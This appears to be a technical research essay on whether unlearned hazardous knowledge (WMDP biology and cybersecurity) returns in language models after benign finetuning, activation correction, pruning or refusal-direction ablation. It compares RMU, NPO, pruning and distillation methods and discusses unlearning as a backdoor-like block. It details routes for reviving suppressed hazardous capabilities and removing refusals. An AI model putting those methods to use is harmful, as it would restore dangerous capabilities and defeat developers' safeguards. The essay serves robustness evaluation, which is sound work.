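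In case 1 the edit runs along $h$: unlearning subtracts $h$ from the weights. The hazardous score falls by 1 and the benign score by $\cos t$. To repair the benign score, finetuning adds $(\cos t)\, b$ to the weights, and this raises the hazardous score by

$$(\cos t)\, b \cdot h = \cos^2 t.$$

The recovered fraction is $\cos^2 t$, which is 75% at 30 degrees and 25% at 60 degrees. One factor of $\cos t$ comes from the edit's damage to the benign score, and the other from the repair's effect on the hazardous score.

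A finetuning corpus can cause a large revival even if no single text in it is closely aligned with the hazard. Suppose the corpus has ten benign texts whose vectors are perpendicular to one another, each with an inner product of 0.3 with $h$. Repairing any one alone restores 9% of the hazardous score, but repairing all ten restores 90%.

Dolgova and Stich (2026) prove in *Forgetting Has Neighbors* that when gradient ascent unlearns one example from a linear regression, the extra squared error on a retained example, compared with retraining, grows with the square of the inner product of the two examples. They also study a method that finetunes on the whole retain set while giving the forget examples random labels. In the limit of long training and vanishing weight decay, the resulting model agrees with a retrained one on the retained examples, but not on other inputs that have a component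 in the direction of the forget examples. Similarly, in Case 1, a fraction $\sin^2 t$ of the drop in the hazardous score remains after the benign score is repaired.

Case 2 has the same angle and kernel as case 1, but unlearning removes only the part of $h$ perpendicular to $b$. The benign score does not change, so finetuning has nothing to repair and the recovered fraction is 0 at any angle.

The edit must also be larger, since lowering the hazardous score by 1 now takes a change of length $1/\sin t$. This length is 2 at 30 degrees and 5.8 at 10 degrees, and no such edit exists when $b$ and $h$ coincide. With many benign texts, the edit must be perpendicular to all of their directions, and it can work only if $h$ lies at least partly outside the space they span.

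In Case 3, $b$ and $h$ are perpendicular, but the two scores share an offset $c$, so they are $b \cdot w + c$ and $h \cdot w + c$. Unlearning lowers $c$ by 1 and leaves $w$ unchanged, so both scores fall by 1. The smallest change that repairs the benign score raises $b \cdot w$ and $c$ by one half each, and the increase in $c$ also restores half of what the hazardous score lost.

With nine benign texts instead of one, all perpendicular to each other and to $h$, the smallest repair restores 90% of the hazardous score, because raising the offset repairs all nine at once. If the offset is counted as a parameter, the gradients of the benign and hazardous scores are no longer perpendicular (the cosine of the angle between them is one half). But the alignment comes entirely from the offset, which holds no benign or hazardous knowledge.

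Something like case 3 can occur in trained networks. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), finetuning on new facts first hid old ones, through a shift that the old and new facts shared, and then restored them by removing that shift once the model had learned the new facts. The paper warns that its minimal model is deliberately extreme and that this recovery is probably weaker on real data. It also cites work from 1987 onwards in which training earlier neural networks on unrelated associations could restore forgotten ones.

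*When Forgotten Facts Return* gives a more general rule for what later training undoes. In a linearised model where this training repairs all the benign scores that the edit changed, it multiplies the edit by a matrix that the paper calls the survival filter. Let $\lambda$ measure how strongly the benign scores respond to a change of the weights in some direction, and let $\sigma$ be a quantity that shrinks as training gets longer. The fraction of the edit that survives in that direction is

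$$\frac{\sigma}{\lambda + \sigma}.$$

If $\lambda$ is nine times $\sigma$, a tenth of the edit survives. If the benign scores do not respond at all, $\lambda$ is zero and the whole edit survives, as in case 2.

### The same knowledge under different edits

The knowledge is the same in cases 1 and 2, yet at 30 degrees three quarters of the hazardous score returns in one and none in the other. In case 3, half the score returns even though the two kinds of knowledge are perpendicular. The fraction recovered therefore depends on the edit as well as the knowledge, so it cannot be used to measure entanglement without some information about the edit.

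Experiments on language models are consistent with this. Chen and colleagues start from the fact that a weight's gradient contains its input $x_j$ as a factor. If benign text never activates input $j$, finetuning on benign text cannot change the weights attached to it, so an edit to those weights should survive. Their method, forget-retain pruning, sets weights to zero if they matter much more for the forget data than for the retain data. They compared it with RMU and selective pruning, an earlier method, on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and finetuned each unlearned model on retain data. Scores are in percent.

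| Model | WMDP cybersecurity after unlearning | After retain-only finetuning | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 58.3 | 58.1 | 78.8 |
| RMU | 47.9 | 55.2 | 78.2 |
| Selective pruning | 51.5 | 51.3 | 76.4 |
| Forget-retain pruning | 42.9 | 41.7 | 66.8 |

The recovered fraction for RMU is 0.70, but this figure is rough because the drop was only 10.4 points. Neither pruning method shows any recovery. All three edits started from the same model, so entanglement in the original model cannot explain the difference between them.

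Forget-retain pruning lowered the model's MMLU score by 12 points. Finetuning then raised it to 70.7%, while the cybersecurity score fell slightly. The model could therefore recover general knowledge despite the damage, but its hazardous knowledge did not return. Selective pruning did much less damage and was equally stable, but it removed the smallest amount of hazardous knowledge. Chen and colleagues describe their argument as local and first-order, and expect it to weaken when the finetuning data include forget examples, which activate the pruned inputs again.

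Ronchetti's method directly attempts case 2. It records the activations that benign questions from the hazardous field produce at a layer, finds the directions that account for 95% of their variance, and allows only edits that do not act on those directions. In the attention layers he edited, these directions took up an average of 8% of the available dimensions, leaving most dimensions free for edits. With a stricter threshold of 99% and large sets of benign questions, between 27% and 73% of the dimensions remained free.

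Leaving many directions free to edit did not guarantee much forgetting. A version that edits the weights in a single step lowered WMDP cybersecurity accuracy from 38.4% to 31.5% on one model and only from 41.1% to 39.1% on another, while accuracy on matched benign questions stayed at 99.6% or higher. The limited forgetting is consistent with much of the hazardous knowledge lying along the protected directions, but an imprecise choice of edit could also explain it. Both versions of the method resisted 100 steps of relearning on hazardous text, but this does not directly test the prediction that training on benign text would restore none of the forgotten knowledge.

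The protection in case 2 also covers only the benign text that the developer planned for. *When Forgotten Facts Return* compared several forgetting losses at similar depths of forgetting, and measured how much more later training raised the forgotten facts' ranking score than it did in a retrained model. The excess was 0.0250 for a plain forgetting loss and 0.0158 when the edit had to be perpendicular to the gradients of the retained facts. The paper's own method, which predicts the effect of later training and optimises the edit against it, reduced the excess to 0.0111. The perpendicular edit still left some excess partly because the later training included true facts that the model had never seen, and their gradients can lie outside the protected space. Someone who finetunes a released model can also choose text that doesn't resemble the benign data the developer used to shape the edit.

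## What benign text has revived in unlearned language models

The recovered fraction depends on both what the model knows and how unlearning changed its weights, so the details of each experiment matter. The experiments on language models differ in most of those details, and the earliest may not have used benign text.

### The test in the WMDP paper

Li and colleagues designed CUT for companies that keep their weights private. In an appendix on what would happen if a developer released the weights, they finetuned Mistral-7B and restored its cybersecurity performance. They chose that model because its instruction-tuned descendant, Zephyr-7B, was hard to finetune on plain documents. The appendix shows the scores only in a figure and does not give the number of training steps.

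The first version of the paper is inconsistent about which corpus it used, but a later version names the forget corpus in both the text and the figure caption, so this was probably not a retain-only test. The LessWrong forum post *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* still lists it among earlier tests that finetuned on unrelated data. The same list includes Deeb and Roger, who finetuned on part of the forget set.

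Even if Li and colleagues did use the retain corpus, the result would be weak evidence about entanglement. To build the forget corpus, they had a language model rate each passage for offensive content from 0 to 10 and kept only passages rated 9 or higher. They don't describe checking that passages in the retain corpus had low ratings. They found those passages by searching GitHub for topics such as operating systems and computer architecture, so some could have contained offensive material. The appendix also doesn't mention finetuning the original Mistral-7B for comparison.

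### Ten samples of general biology

Łucki and colleagues provide much better evidence. They finetuned three versions of Zephyr-7B: one unlearned with RMU, one unlearned with NPO, and one trained with DPO to refuse hazardous questions. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a smaller set of weights added to them. They trained on one sample per step and went through the data three times, so 10 samples took 30 steps and 1,000 samples took 3,000.

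The table gives percentage scores on WMDP's biology questions. The original model scored 64.4%. The last column shows the best result Łucki and colleagues obtained with five samples of hazardous text.

| Version | Before finetuning | After 10 retain samples | Recovered fraction | After 5 forget samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 61.6 | 0.92 | 62.4 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 52.7 | 0.66 | 47.4 |
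| DPO | 27.9 | 57.0 | 0.80 | 57.3 |

The models very probably did not learn the answers from the benign samples. The RMU model gained 31.7 points on 1,273 questions, or about 400 more correct answers. Its ten samples came from general biology papers and contained at most 1,024 tokens each, far too little text to supply 400 specific facts. The NPO model gained nearly 300 correct answers after finetuning on ten multiple-choice questions with their solutions.

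The comparison with hazardous text also suggests that the models weren't learning the facts from the finetuning text. If they had been, finetuning on the forget samples should have worked much better than finetuning on the retain samples. It worked slightly better on two of the models and worse on NPO, though there were only half as many forget samples.

All three versions recovered fully with 1,000 retain samples, but this is weaker evidence of where the answers came from. By then the RMU model could have trained on up to a million tokens of biology, which gave it more chance to learn the answers from that text. The number of training steps also grew with the number of samples, so this result can't separate the effect of more varied text from that of more training.

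The recovered fractions do not rank the methods fairly, because Łucki and colleagues finetuned the RMU model on raw documents but the NPO and DPO models on multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o mini had written from those documents. NPO recovered less than the other methods throughout their tests, which they took as a sign of deeper unlearning. The comparison with DPO supports this reading, since both models were finetuned on the same kind of text, but the gap between NPO and RMU could be partly due to the different text.

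Finetuning on questions also trains the model on the test's four-option format, which might help if the model had partly lost the ability to match a letter to an answer.

During unlearning, the NPO and DPO models had already trained on correctly answered questions from the same generated retain set to protect their benign knowledge. Finetuning on ten more questions of the same kind still restored most of the hazardous score. One possible reason is that the protection had been incomplete. The NPO model's MMLU score had fallen from 58.1% to 52.1% and the DPO model's to 49.7%, which left plenty of benign damage for the finetuning to repair. However, the RMU model recovered the most despite having lost only one point on MMLU, though that average hides the damage to virology.

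Part of the damage extended well beyond biology. Łucki and colleagues also trained separate versions of the model on cybersecurity, and they tested every version on all three WMDP subjects. On cybersecurity, the version trained to refuse biology questions scored 33.5% and the version trained to refuse cybersecurity questions scored 33.7%. Li and colleagues had measured 44.0% for the original Zephyr-7B. On chemistry, which neither version had been trained to refuse, the biology version scored 28.6% and the cybersecurity version scored 41.6%.

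NPO was more selective. Applying it to biology left cybersecurity at 36.9%, and applying it to cybersecurity left biology at 62.0%, close to its original score.

At least for the refusal-trained model, some of the drop in the biology score probably came from a broad disruption that wasn't specific to hazardous biology. Finetuning on almost any questions with correct answers might repair that part. This could be checked by measuring the model's chemistry score before and after finetuning it on biology. If its chemistry score rose along with its hazardous biology score, a special link between hazardous and ordinary biology could not explain the whole revival.

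Łucki and colleagues do not report a score for the original Zephyr-7B after the same finetuning, so the gain that ten biology samples would give any model is unknown. That gain can hardly account for 30 points. It could matter more for the claim of full recovery at 1,000 samples, where a model might return to 64.4% partly by learning new facts, even if a few of the old ones were permanently lost.

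### What general text would show

Łucki and colleagues call the biology papers unrelated information, but the argument for entanglement holds only if the papers are related to the hazardous knowledge. The ten-sample result does not favour either description, though a comparison with text from outside biology could support one over the other.

The study included a comparison with samples from Wikitext, although the figures quoted in its discussion are for the retain and forget corpora. If same-domain entanglement explains the revival, general biology text should restore more of the hazardous score than the same number of Wikipedia articles. If Wikipedia articles restore just as much, the revival does not support a special link between hazardous and ordinary biology. The hazardous knowledge could still be entangled with language ability as a whole, but that is a much weaker claim, and it is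 hard to distinguish from the claim that the unlearning edit was fragile and almost any training would undo it.

The comparison is informative only at small sample sizes, because any difference between the two kinds of text disappears once both have restored the score to its original level. With RMU, there is little room for a difference even at ten samples, since general biology text had already recovered 92% of the lost score.

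RMU's retain set was Wikitext, so a smaller revival from Wikitext could simply mean that unlearning had done less damage on that text. By contrast, the retain data for NPO and DPO included questions from the biology corpus and nothing from Wikitext. A clear advantage for biology text on all three models would be better evidence of a same-domain link than an advantage on RMU alone, because the choice of retain data could not explain it on all three.

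If finetuning on biology papers revived more hazardous knowledge than finetuning on random Wikipedia articles, that would still not show that the original model had entangled the two kinds of knowledge. Biology text may also be better at weakening the scrambling that RMU added. Łucki and colleagues found that RMU is highly sensitive to keywords, and that a hazardous concept in a prompt triggers distortion of the activations for every later token. Biology papers are more likely than random Wikipedia articles to trigger this distortion.

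### Articles chosen around the test questions

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu and colleagues used benign text that was closer to the hazardous material than the general-biology corpus was. They reasoned that a forget set usually contains some harmless public knowledge, which unlearning suppresses along with the hazardous material, so reteaching the harmless part may "jog" the model's memory of the rest.

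The study tested Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B after unlearning on the biology and cybersecurity forget corpora, using gradient ascent as the baseline along with NPO and three other methods. The finetuning text was based on 15 WMDP questions whose answers the model had unlearned, and on public articles related to each question. A GPT model then wrote paragraphs of general knowledge on the same topics, which were checked to make sure they contained no direct answer to any evaluation question. The study criticizes an earlier test on the Harry Potter novels for finetuning on the first three books, which directly answered some of the test questions.

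To test the model, Hu and colleagues chose 70 WMDP questions at random, removed the answer options and had it write its own answers. GPT-4 scored each answer for relevance. Zephyr-7B's answer to one question scored 8 before unlearning, 1 afterwards, and 8 again after finetuning on two public articles. Hu and colleagues report that the gradient-based unlearning methods they tried were generally vulnerable to this kind of finetuning.

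Free-form answers are in some ways a more demanding test than multiple choice, because the model can't succeed by guessing a letter. But the score also depends on fluency. In the example that scored 1, the unlearned model's answer was full of stray apostrophes and word fragments. Gradient ascent often damages a model's language in this way, and any finetuning on clean prose may repair it. A rise from 1 to 8 therefore reflects the return of coherent writing as well as any knowledge that returned. Asking the same models harmless biology questions in the same format could help separate the two. If those scores rose just as much, much of the apparent revival would be due to recovered fluency. It would also help to check the answers against the benchmark's key, since a fluent and relevant answer may still be wrong.

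Hu and colleagues chose their finetuning articles by starting from the benchmark questions. This makes the experiment a realistic security test, since an attacker would naturally look for articles on the topics of interest, but a less clean test of entanglement than finetuning on a general corpus. An article that doesn't state an answer can still name the organisms, processes or tools that the question is about, which could help the model infer the answer or recover the vocabulary needed to give it. A revival from such text shows that closely related public information is enough to restore hazardous answers, but not that biology text in general would do the same.

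Hu and colleagues ran a similar experiment on text from a Harry Potter novel. They finetuned a model until it had memorised the text, then used unlearning to remove it. Finetuning the model on general descriptions of the main characters, written by GPT-4, was enough to make it complete sentences from the novel again. The model probably didn't infer these sentences, because nobody could work out an author's exact wording from a description of the characters, so the wording must still have been in the weights. However, the characters' names appear in both texts, so the shared words may have contributed more to the revival than any shared knowledge.

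Hu and colleagues' other experiments used part of the forget set, so they are not retain-only tests, but they give some idea of how the amount of training matters. In one, the small model Phi-1.5 unlearned the TOFU questions about ten invented authors. They then finetuned it on questions about one of an author's books and tested whether it could name another. It succeeded more than 70% of the time when unlearning had been brief, and less often when unlearning had gone further. The success rate also fell when finetuning continued past 40 steps, regardless of how far unlearning had gone. An experiment that tries only one training length could therefore miss a revival by training too much or too little.

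### Finetuning on the retain set itself

A researcher can also finetune an unlearned model on the exact retain set used in unlearning. This should be a mild test, because the unlearning method is designed to preserve performance on that text, and if it succeeded, finetuning should barely change the weights. Revival of the hazardous knowledge would suggest that the method had damaged even the knowledge it was meant to protect. Resistance is less informative, because other benign text might still undo the unlearning.

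In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, finetuning on retain data undid most of RMU's effect, but both pruning methods resisted it.

How much this kind of test can show depends on what the retain set contains. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SUITE, a dataset built to mark the boundary between forget and retain knowledge more precisely. Its four forget topics are real events and episodes from public figures' lives, including the Challenger disaster, and each has 25 facts to forget. SUITE does not use WMDP. Peleg and colleagues chose facts that models learn in pretraining because they think invented facts added by finetuning do not reflect how the forget set is entangled with a deployed model's other knowledge. The drawback is that a reference model, pretrained without those facts, would be too expensive to train.

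The retain questions in SUITE relate to the forget topic, the Challenger disaster, in different ways. Some are about the shuttle but not the disaster, such as the year of its first flight. Others get further from the topic in 16 steps, through other shuttles, other accidents and more distant subjects. One group copies the form of the forget questions but is about something unrelated, and another uses a word from the topic in a different sense, as in a question about the Challenger Deep, part of an ocean trench. Finetuning on each group separately would help show whether revival depends on shared subject, sentence structure or vocabulary.

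SUITE also has several kinds of forget question. A direct question names the disaster and asks for a fact about it. A reverse question gives the fact and asks for the disaster, and an indirect question requires the model to work out which disaster is meant. Peleg and colleagues count a fact as forgotten only if no wording of the question elicits it. They scored Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the Challenger topic after unlearning with each method, before any further finetuning. The table shows the percentage of the 25 facts that the model still knew and its average accuracy on the retain questions. GradDiff is gradient ascent with a retain term, and JensUn++ is Peleg and colleagues' own method.

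| Method | Known, direct questions | Known, reverse questions | Known, any question | Retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92 | 100 | 100 | 51.1 |
| GradDiff | 4 | 0 | 4 | 45.2 |
| NPO | 8 | 0 | 12 | 39.8 |
| RMU | 8 | 96 | 100 | 49.8 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.5 |

The RMU result shows how much a recovered fraction can depend on the choice of questions. RMU removed 84 points on direct questions, so any later rise on them would look like the return of lost knowledge. But it removed nothing when all the questions are counted together, and the recovered fraction is undefined when the drop is zero. A retain-only test that used only direct questions could therefore show a large revival of facts that the model had never stopped revealing.

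The training data also had a large effect on how much damage unlearning left for benign finetuning to repair. When Peleg and colleagues ran GradDiff on LKF\*, a dataset adapted from earlier work on historical facts, retain accuracy fell from 51.1% to 23.8%. When they used SUITE instead, it fell only to 45.2%, and the model forgot more of the target facts. The original model, forget topic and unlearning method were the same in both cases, so entanglement in the original model cannot explain the difference. In the linear model of case 1, a revival begins with the repair of benign damage. One would therefore expect finetuning on retain data to revive less after unlearning with SUITE, which left about 6 points of such damage, than with LKF\*, which left about 27.

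JensUn++ has the best scores in the table, but they do not show that it would resist benign finetuning. It trains the model to answer forget questions with a refusal, and finetuning on ten benign samples undid most of the refusal training that Łucki and colleagues tested.

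## The alternative that the knowledge was only suppressed

Refusal training leaves hazardous knowledge in the weights and stops the model from using it. On the suppression account, most unlearning does much the same, and later finetuning restores the capability by weakening the suppression. If so, step 3 of the argument for entanglement, that the knowledge survived unlearning, is true, but step 4, that it came back because it shares structure with benign knowledge, is false.

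*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (2026) gives a harmless example of such a block. A sparse autoencoder breaks down a model's activations into features, some of which correspond to recognisable things such as a language. Suppressing a single French-specific feature in Gemma 3 stopped it from producing French, but it still understood French and did as well as before on MMLU. Anyone who tested only its writing would have concluded that it had forgotten the language. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) says that most gradient-based unlearning methods likewise change the output but may leave the knowledge in the weights.

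### What suppression predicts

If unlearning only blocked access to the facts, finetuning would not have to teach them again, so a few steps should be enough to restore them. Refusal training should be about as easy to undo as unlearning, and finetuning on text unrelated to the hazard should also work. Łucki and colleagues found that 30 training steps recovered most of the lost score, and that finetuning undid refusal training in much the same way as it undid RMU and NPO. But they finetuned on biology, so their results are weak evidence about unrelated text.

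If unlearning only blocked the knowledge, finetuning on unrelated text could remove the block in two ways. The block might slightly disrupt the model even on that text, which would produce a gradient that weakens it. A block with no effect on the text would produce no such gradient, but finetuning might still remove it by accident, because training changes shared weights for other reasons and nothing in the new loss preserves the block.

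The 2026 LessWrong study of knowledge recovery used finetuning data further from biology. It finetuned six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP's biology questions. In the table, IDK-AP is a method that trains the model to answer "I don't know", and ILU is an addition meant to help unlearning survive later finetuning.

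| Version | WMDP biology before | After finetuning on mathematics | Recovered fraction | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 | 69.5 | 0.92 | −3.3 |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0 | 57.8 | 0.61 | −5.9 |
| NPO | 26.8 | 49.3 | 0.48 | −1.8 |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2 | 44.3 | 0.37 | +2.4 |
| GradDiff | 26.4 | 54.1 | 0.59 | +29.8 |
| IDK-AP | 35.2 | 40.4 | 0.14 | −6.2 |

The RMU result is hard to explain by a special link between hazardous and ordinary biology, because finetuning on school mathematics, which contains no biology, restored nearly all of the lost score while general knowledge got slightly worse. With GradDiff, by contrast, unlearning had reduced the model's MMLU score to 24.9%, about what guessing would give, so finetuning probably restored the model's general ability and raised the biology score along with everything else.

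The IDK-AP result fits poorly with the simplest version of the suppression account. A model that has only learned to answer "I don't know" should be among the easiest to restore, but this one recovered least.

Deeb and Roger provide another possible case of revival by unrelated text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* reports that they found finetuning on subjects such as chemistry could undo the unlearning of MMLU's business questions. But their tests normally finetune on part of the unlearned material, so the model may have unlearned the chemistry questions too. The result would then show that one block covered several unrelated subjects, which still fits suppression, but it wouldn't show that benign text can lift the block.

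### Recovery without changing the weights

A critic can always object that a model learned something new during finetuning. Feng and colleagues make this objection to some of the evidence that unlearning is shallow, because the evaluations add substantial new information to the model. Experiments that do not change the weights avoid this problem.

Łucki and colleagues estimated how unlearning shifted the activations at each layer and cancelled that shift while the model answered questions. The RMU model then scored 64.7% on WMDP biology, compared with 64.4% for the original model. The refusal-trained model reached 50.7% and the NPO model 45.1%, which are recovered fractions of 0.62 and 0.45.

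The correction is the same for every question, so it can hardly have supplied the answers to hundreds of them. The RMU model's weights must still have held almost everything needed to answer them. Łucki and colleagues estimated the shift by comparison with the original model, but they also developed a version of the method that doesn't require that model.

Pruning, which sets selected weights to zero, gave a similar result. Pruning 0.9% of the RMU model's weights raised its score from 29.9% to 54.0%, and pruning 2.0% of the NPO model's weights raised its score from 29.5% to 40.4%. Pruning cannot add facts about biology, but it can remove whatever kept the model from using facts it already had.

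In an earlier analysis, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, Arditi and Chughtai (2024) explained that RMU floods the model's activations with "junk" in hazardous contexts. Clearing the junk made the model mostly coherent again and recovered much of the hazardous knowledge, but not all of it. They concluded that RMU also has a deeper mechanism, which keeps some knowledge inaccessible even without the junk. Łucki and colleagues report a score of 54.2% for this intervention, which removes a single direction from the activations at all layers. Their own correction, which uses a separate direction for each layer, recovered the rest of the knowledge in this model without changing the weights.

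Suppression explains less for NPO, where the correction recovered under half of the lost score. The correction also lowered the model's MMLU score from 52.1% to 45.6%, so it did some damage of its own. Łucki and colleagues see NPO's resistance as a sign of deep unlearning. Some of the knowledge may be gone, or it may be blocked in a way too complicated for one direction per layer to describe. Finetuning on ten benign samples recovered more than the correction did, which suggests that at least part of the knowledge the correction missed was still in the model.

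If cancelling the block restores the whole score, the cancellation is enough to explain a recovery under finetuning, so the recovery is not evidence for entanglement. Hazardous and benign knowledge may still be entangled in the original model, since a block can also cover entangled knowledge.

### Testing for a refusal mechanism

Unlearning could suppress knowledge in one way by teaching the model to refuse, using the mechanism that chat models already have for declining harmful requests. Earlier work found that a single direction in the activations largely controls this mechanism, so removing that direction makes a model comply.

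The LessWrong study looked for this direction in the same six models and found a clean one only in the version that used RMU with ILU. Removing it cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to 0%, but the WMDP score did not recover. The 95% confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points.

The test could not be run properly on the other five models. Removing the candidate direction from the plain RMU model only partly reduced its refusals. The IDK-AP model already refused none of the harmful requests, although the original Llama had refused 98%. GradDiff and both NPO models produced text too degenerate to interpret. The study therefore found one clear negative result and, in the other models, no sign that refusal was hiding the knowledge.

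The same RMU-with-ILU model shows why this does not refute suppression in general. When the study removed a different direction, based on how unlearning had changed the activations on hazardous text, the score rose from 34.3% to 57.9%, recovering 61% of the lost score. Something other than the refusal mechanism was blocking the knowledge. The same method recovered 57% of the lost score in the plain RMU model and 19% in the IDK-AP model. It recovered 64% in the NPO model, but that model's text remained incoherent whatever the prompt, so the figure may not reflect usable knowledge.

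Even for RMU, the multiple-choice scores probably exaggerate the recovery. When the models wrote out their reasoning on a sample of questions they newly answered correctly, the reasoning supported the answer in 40% of cases for RMU and 47% for RMU with ILU. On questions the models had answered correctly all along, the figures were only 63% and 60%, which means much of the incoherence was there before the intervention.

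A block can also act at different depths in the network. Łucki and colleagues tried to read answers from the activations at intermediate layers. Accuracy at the best layer was 48.2% for the refusal-trained model, 38.6% for NPO and 31.8% for RMU. Apparently, the refusal-trained model still computed many of the answers but did not output them, while RMU interfered before the answers formed. This would explain why Li and colleagues' linear probes found so little in RMU models.

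### Matching outputs and distilling

Unlearning is usually defined as producing a model that behaves like one trained without the forget set. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether this behaviour is enough. They trained a small language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a reference model of the same design on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the reference model's output probabilities on both languages, until the two models behaved almost identically.

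The formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the other model when both were finetuned on it. The same happened in a second experiment, where the models had to unlearn multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. A model can therefore behave like one that never had a capability and still learn that capability faster.

The head start must come from the weights. Lee and colleagues also trained a model with random weights to reproduce the same outputs, and it relearned the forgotten material about as slowly as the reference model. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. It transfers the capabilities that the teacher model shows in its outputs, but few that the teacher has and does not use.

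In practice there is no reference model to copy, so Lee and colleagues used a model that had undergone ordinary unlearning as the teacher. Distilling it into a fresh network made relearning much slower, in some cases nearly as slow as in the reference model. How well this works depends on how well the teacher suppresses the capability. On arithmetic, a teacher unlearned with RMU had 62% accuracy on the retained operations and 6.8% on the forgotten ones, while a teacher unlearned with another method had 80% and 1.3%. The RMU teacher's student was less resistant to relearning than the other teacher's student.

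A cheaper version, called UNDO, damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation, so that training does not have to start from nothing. If $\theta_u$ is the weights after unlearning and $N$ is random noise, the damaged weights are

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_u + \alpha\beta N.$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how much of the old network is lost, and $\beta$ scales the noise. Larger values of $\alpha$ made the model more resistant to relearning but required more training to repair it. UNDO at its strongest setting matched the resistance of a model trained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute.

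These experiments used finetuning on the forget set, so the fast relearning shows that something survived output training, but not that finetuning on benign text would restore it. They provide more indirect evidence about entanglement. If benign behaviour could not exist without the hazardous capability, a student would have to acquire both from its teacher. The arithmetic students learned to add and subtract but remained slow to relearn multiplication and division, although the operations are closely related.

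The evidence is weaker for hazardous biology. UNDO made Gemma-2-2B more resistant to relearning WMDP material, but MMLU scores fell by an average of 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that undertraining caused the drop, since their distillation used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining. Some general knowledge might also have been hard to keep without the hazardous knowledge, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

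### A shared inhibitor

*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more specific form of suppression, in which unlearning installs an inhibitor, a mechanism that suppresses the response in certain contexts. If all the forgotten facts share one inhibitor, relearning a few of them disables it, and the model can then produce the others again.

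If the knowledge was only suppressed, several distinct inhibitors should be harder to disable than one. Qian and colleagues create them by dividing the forget set into parts and unlearning the parts in stages. With two parts, A and B, the first stage unlearns A while retaining B, which forces the model to build an inhibitor that affects only A. The second stage unlearns both. Relearning B should then disable whatever suppresses B but leave the inhibitor specific to A active.

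The first test of layered unlearning used a simple classifier that had to recognise clusters of points in a plane. After ordinary unlearning, relearning B raised accuracy on A from 0.02 to 0.93. After layered unlearning, accuracy on A rose from 0.01 to only 0.30. But relearning A still brought accuracy on B back to 0.96, so layered unlearning limited recovery in only one direction.

Layered RMU produced a similar one-way barrier in Zephyr-7B. The questions were assigned to parts A and B at random, so in the original model A should be related to B in the same way as B is to A. Entanglement between the questions therefore cannot explain why relearning transferred better in one direction, but the order in which the model unlearned them can.

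In the classifier, relearning also transferred much more when the clusters in A, B and the retain set were mixed together than when each set occupied its own region. Where sets overlap, lifting the inhibition on one also lifts it on its neighbours. Some of the transfer might not involve stored knowledge, since a classifier that had never seen A could also improve on it by learning nearby points from B.

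All this concerns cases where relearning one part of the forget set recovers another. The inhibitor can explain a revival from benign text only if it is also active on that text, at least weakly.

### Distance from the original weights

If unlearning leaves the knowledge in place and adds a block, it may need to change the weights only slightly. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, examined whether small changes go with easy revival. They worked with image classifiers, which had to forget particular training images, and finetuned them on the retain set. (A classifier retrained without those images showed no comparable revival.)

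They measured the straight-line distance between the weights before and after unlearning. The methods after which the unlearned knowledge returned most readily had barely moved the weights. Circuit Breakers, which works on activations much as RMU does, was one of these methods. Methods that moved the weights further were generally more resistant to the knowledge returning.

The second measure was whether a loss barrier separates the two models. For original weights $\theta_0$ and unlearned weights $\theta_u$, they tested the models along the line

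$$\theta(m) = (1-m)\,\theta_0 + m\,\theta_u, \qquad 0 \le m \le 1.$$

Accuracy collapsed partway along the line between the weights of the original classifier and those of the retrained one. It did not collapse between the original weights and those produced by SCRUB, a vulnerable method, so a model could move from the unlearned weights back to the original ones without ever performing badly. Finetuning on the retain set would not discourage this, because the original weights already performed very well on that set.

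Siddiqui and colleagues then designed methods to increase the distance or the barrier. One adds random noise to all the weights and repairs the model on the retain set, much as UNDO does. Another directly rewards distance from the original weights. Both resisted revival much better than existing methods. A third method was less effective. It created a large barrier but moved the weights relatively little, so they consider distance the more reliable predictor. The most resistant methods also had the lowest test accuracy, which suggests that moving the weights far enough to lose the forgotten images also lost other things.

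Distance is unlikely to be the whole cause of the resistance. In case 2 of the linear model, the edit survived because of its direction, not its length. But it also had to be longer than the edit in case 1, so distance and resistance would tend to be correlated even if distance did not cause resistance.

The revival was somewhat weaker when the finetuning images came from the test set, which the classifier had never seen, than when they came from its original training set. This also favours a return to the original state over new learning. The classifier should learn at least as much from new images of the same kinds, but those images are less closely tied to its earlier solution.

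Small edits may also be vulnerable to rounding. Siddiqui and colleagues cite work in which rounding a language model's weights to fewer digits restored unlearned knowledge, possibly because the rounding erased the edit. Rounding did not restore unlearned knowledge in their own image classifiers, so finetuning can revive a model's knowledge even when rounding does not.

### A block triggered by biology

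The suppression account, as described so far, predicts that finetuning on almost any text will revive the knowledge. A stronger effect from same-domain text would fit entanglement better than this version of the account, but it would also fit a block that responds to biology in general.

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to expect blocks to respond too broadly. It compares unlearning to planting a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave whenever a certain trigger appears in its input. Under RMU, the model learns to associate words in the hazardous text with the meaningless activations, and those words act as triggers wherever they appear.

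To test this, Dang and colleagues replaced one wrong answer in each MMLU question with a term common in the forget set, leaving the question and its correct answer unchanged. Accuracy fell by an average of 23.3% for RMU and two variants of it, and by 43.3% for six versions of NPO, DPO and a related method. For the RMU family, accuracy on these harmless questions fell further as they increased the size of the meaningless vector, which strengthens the block.

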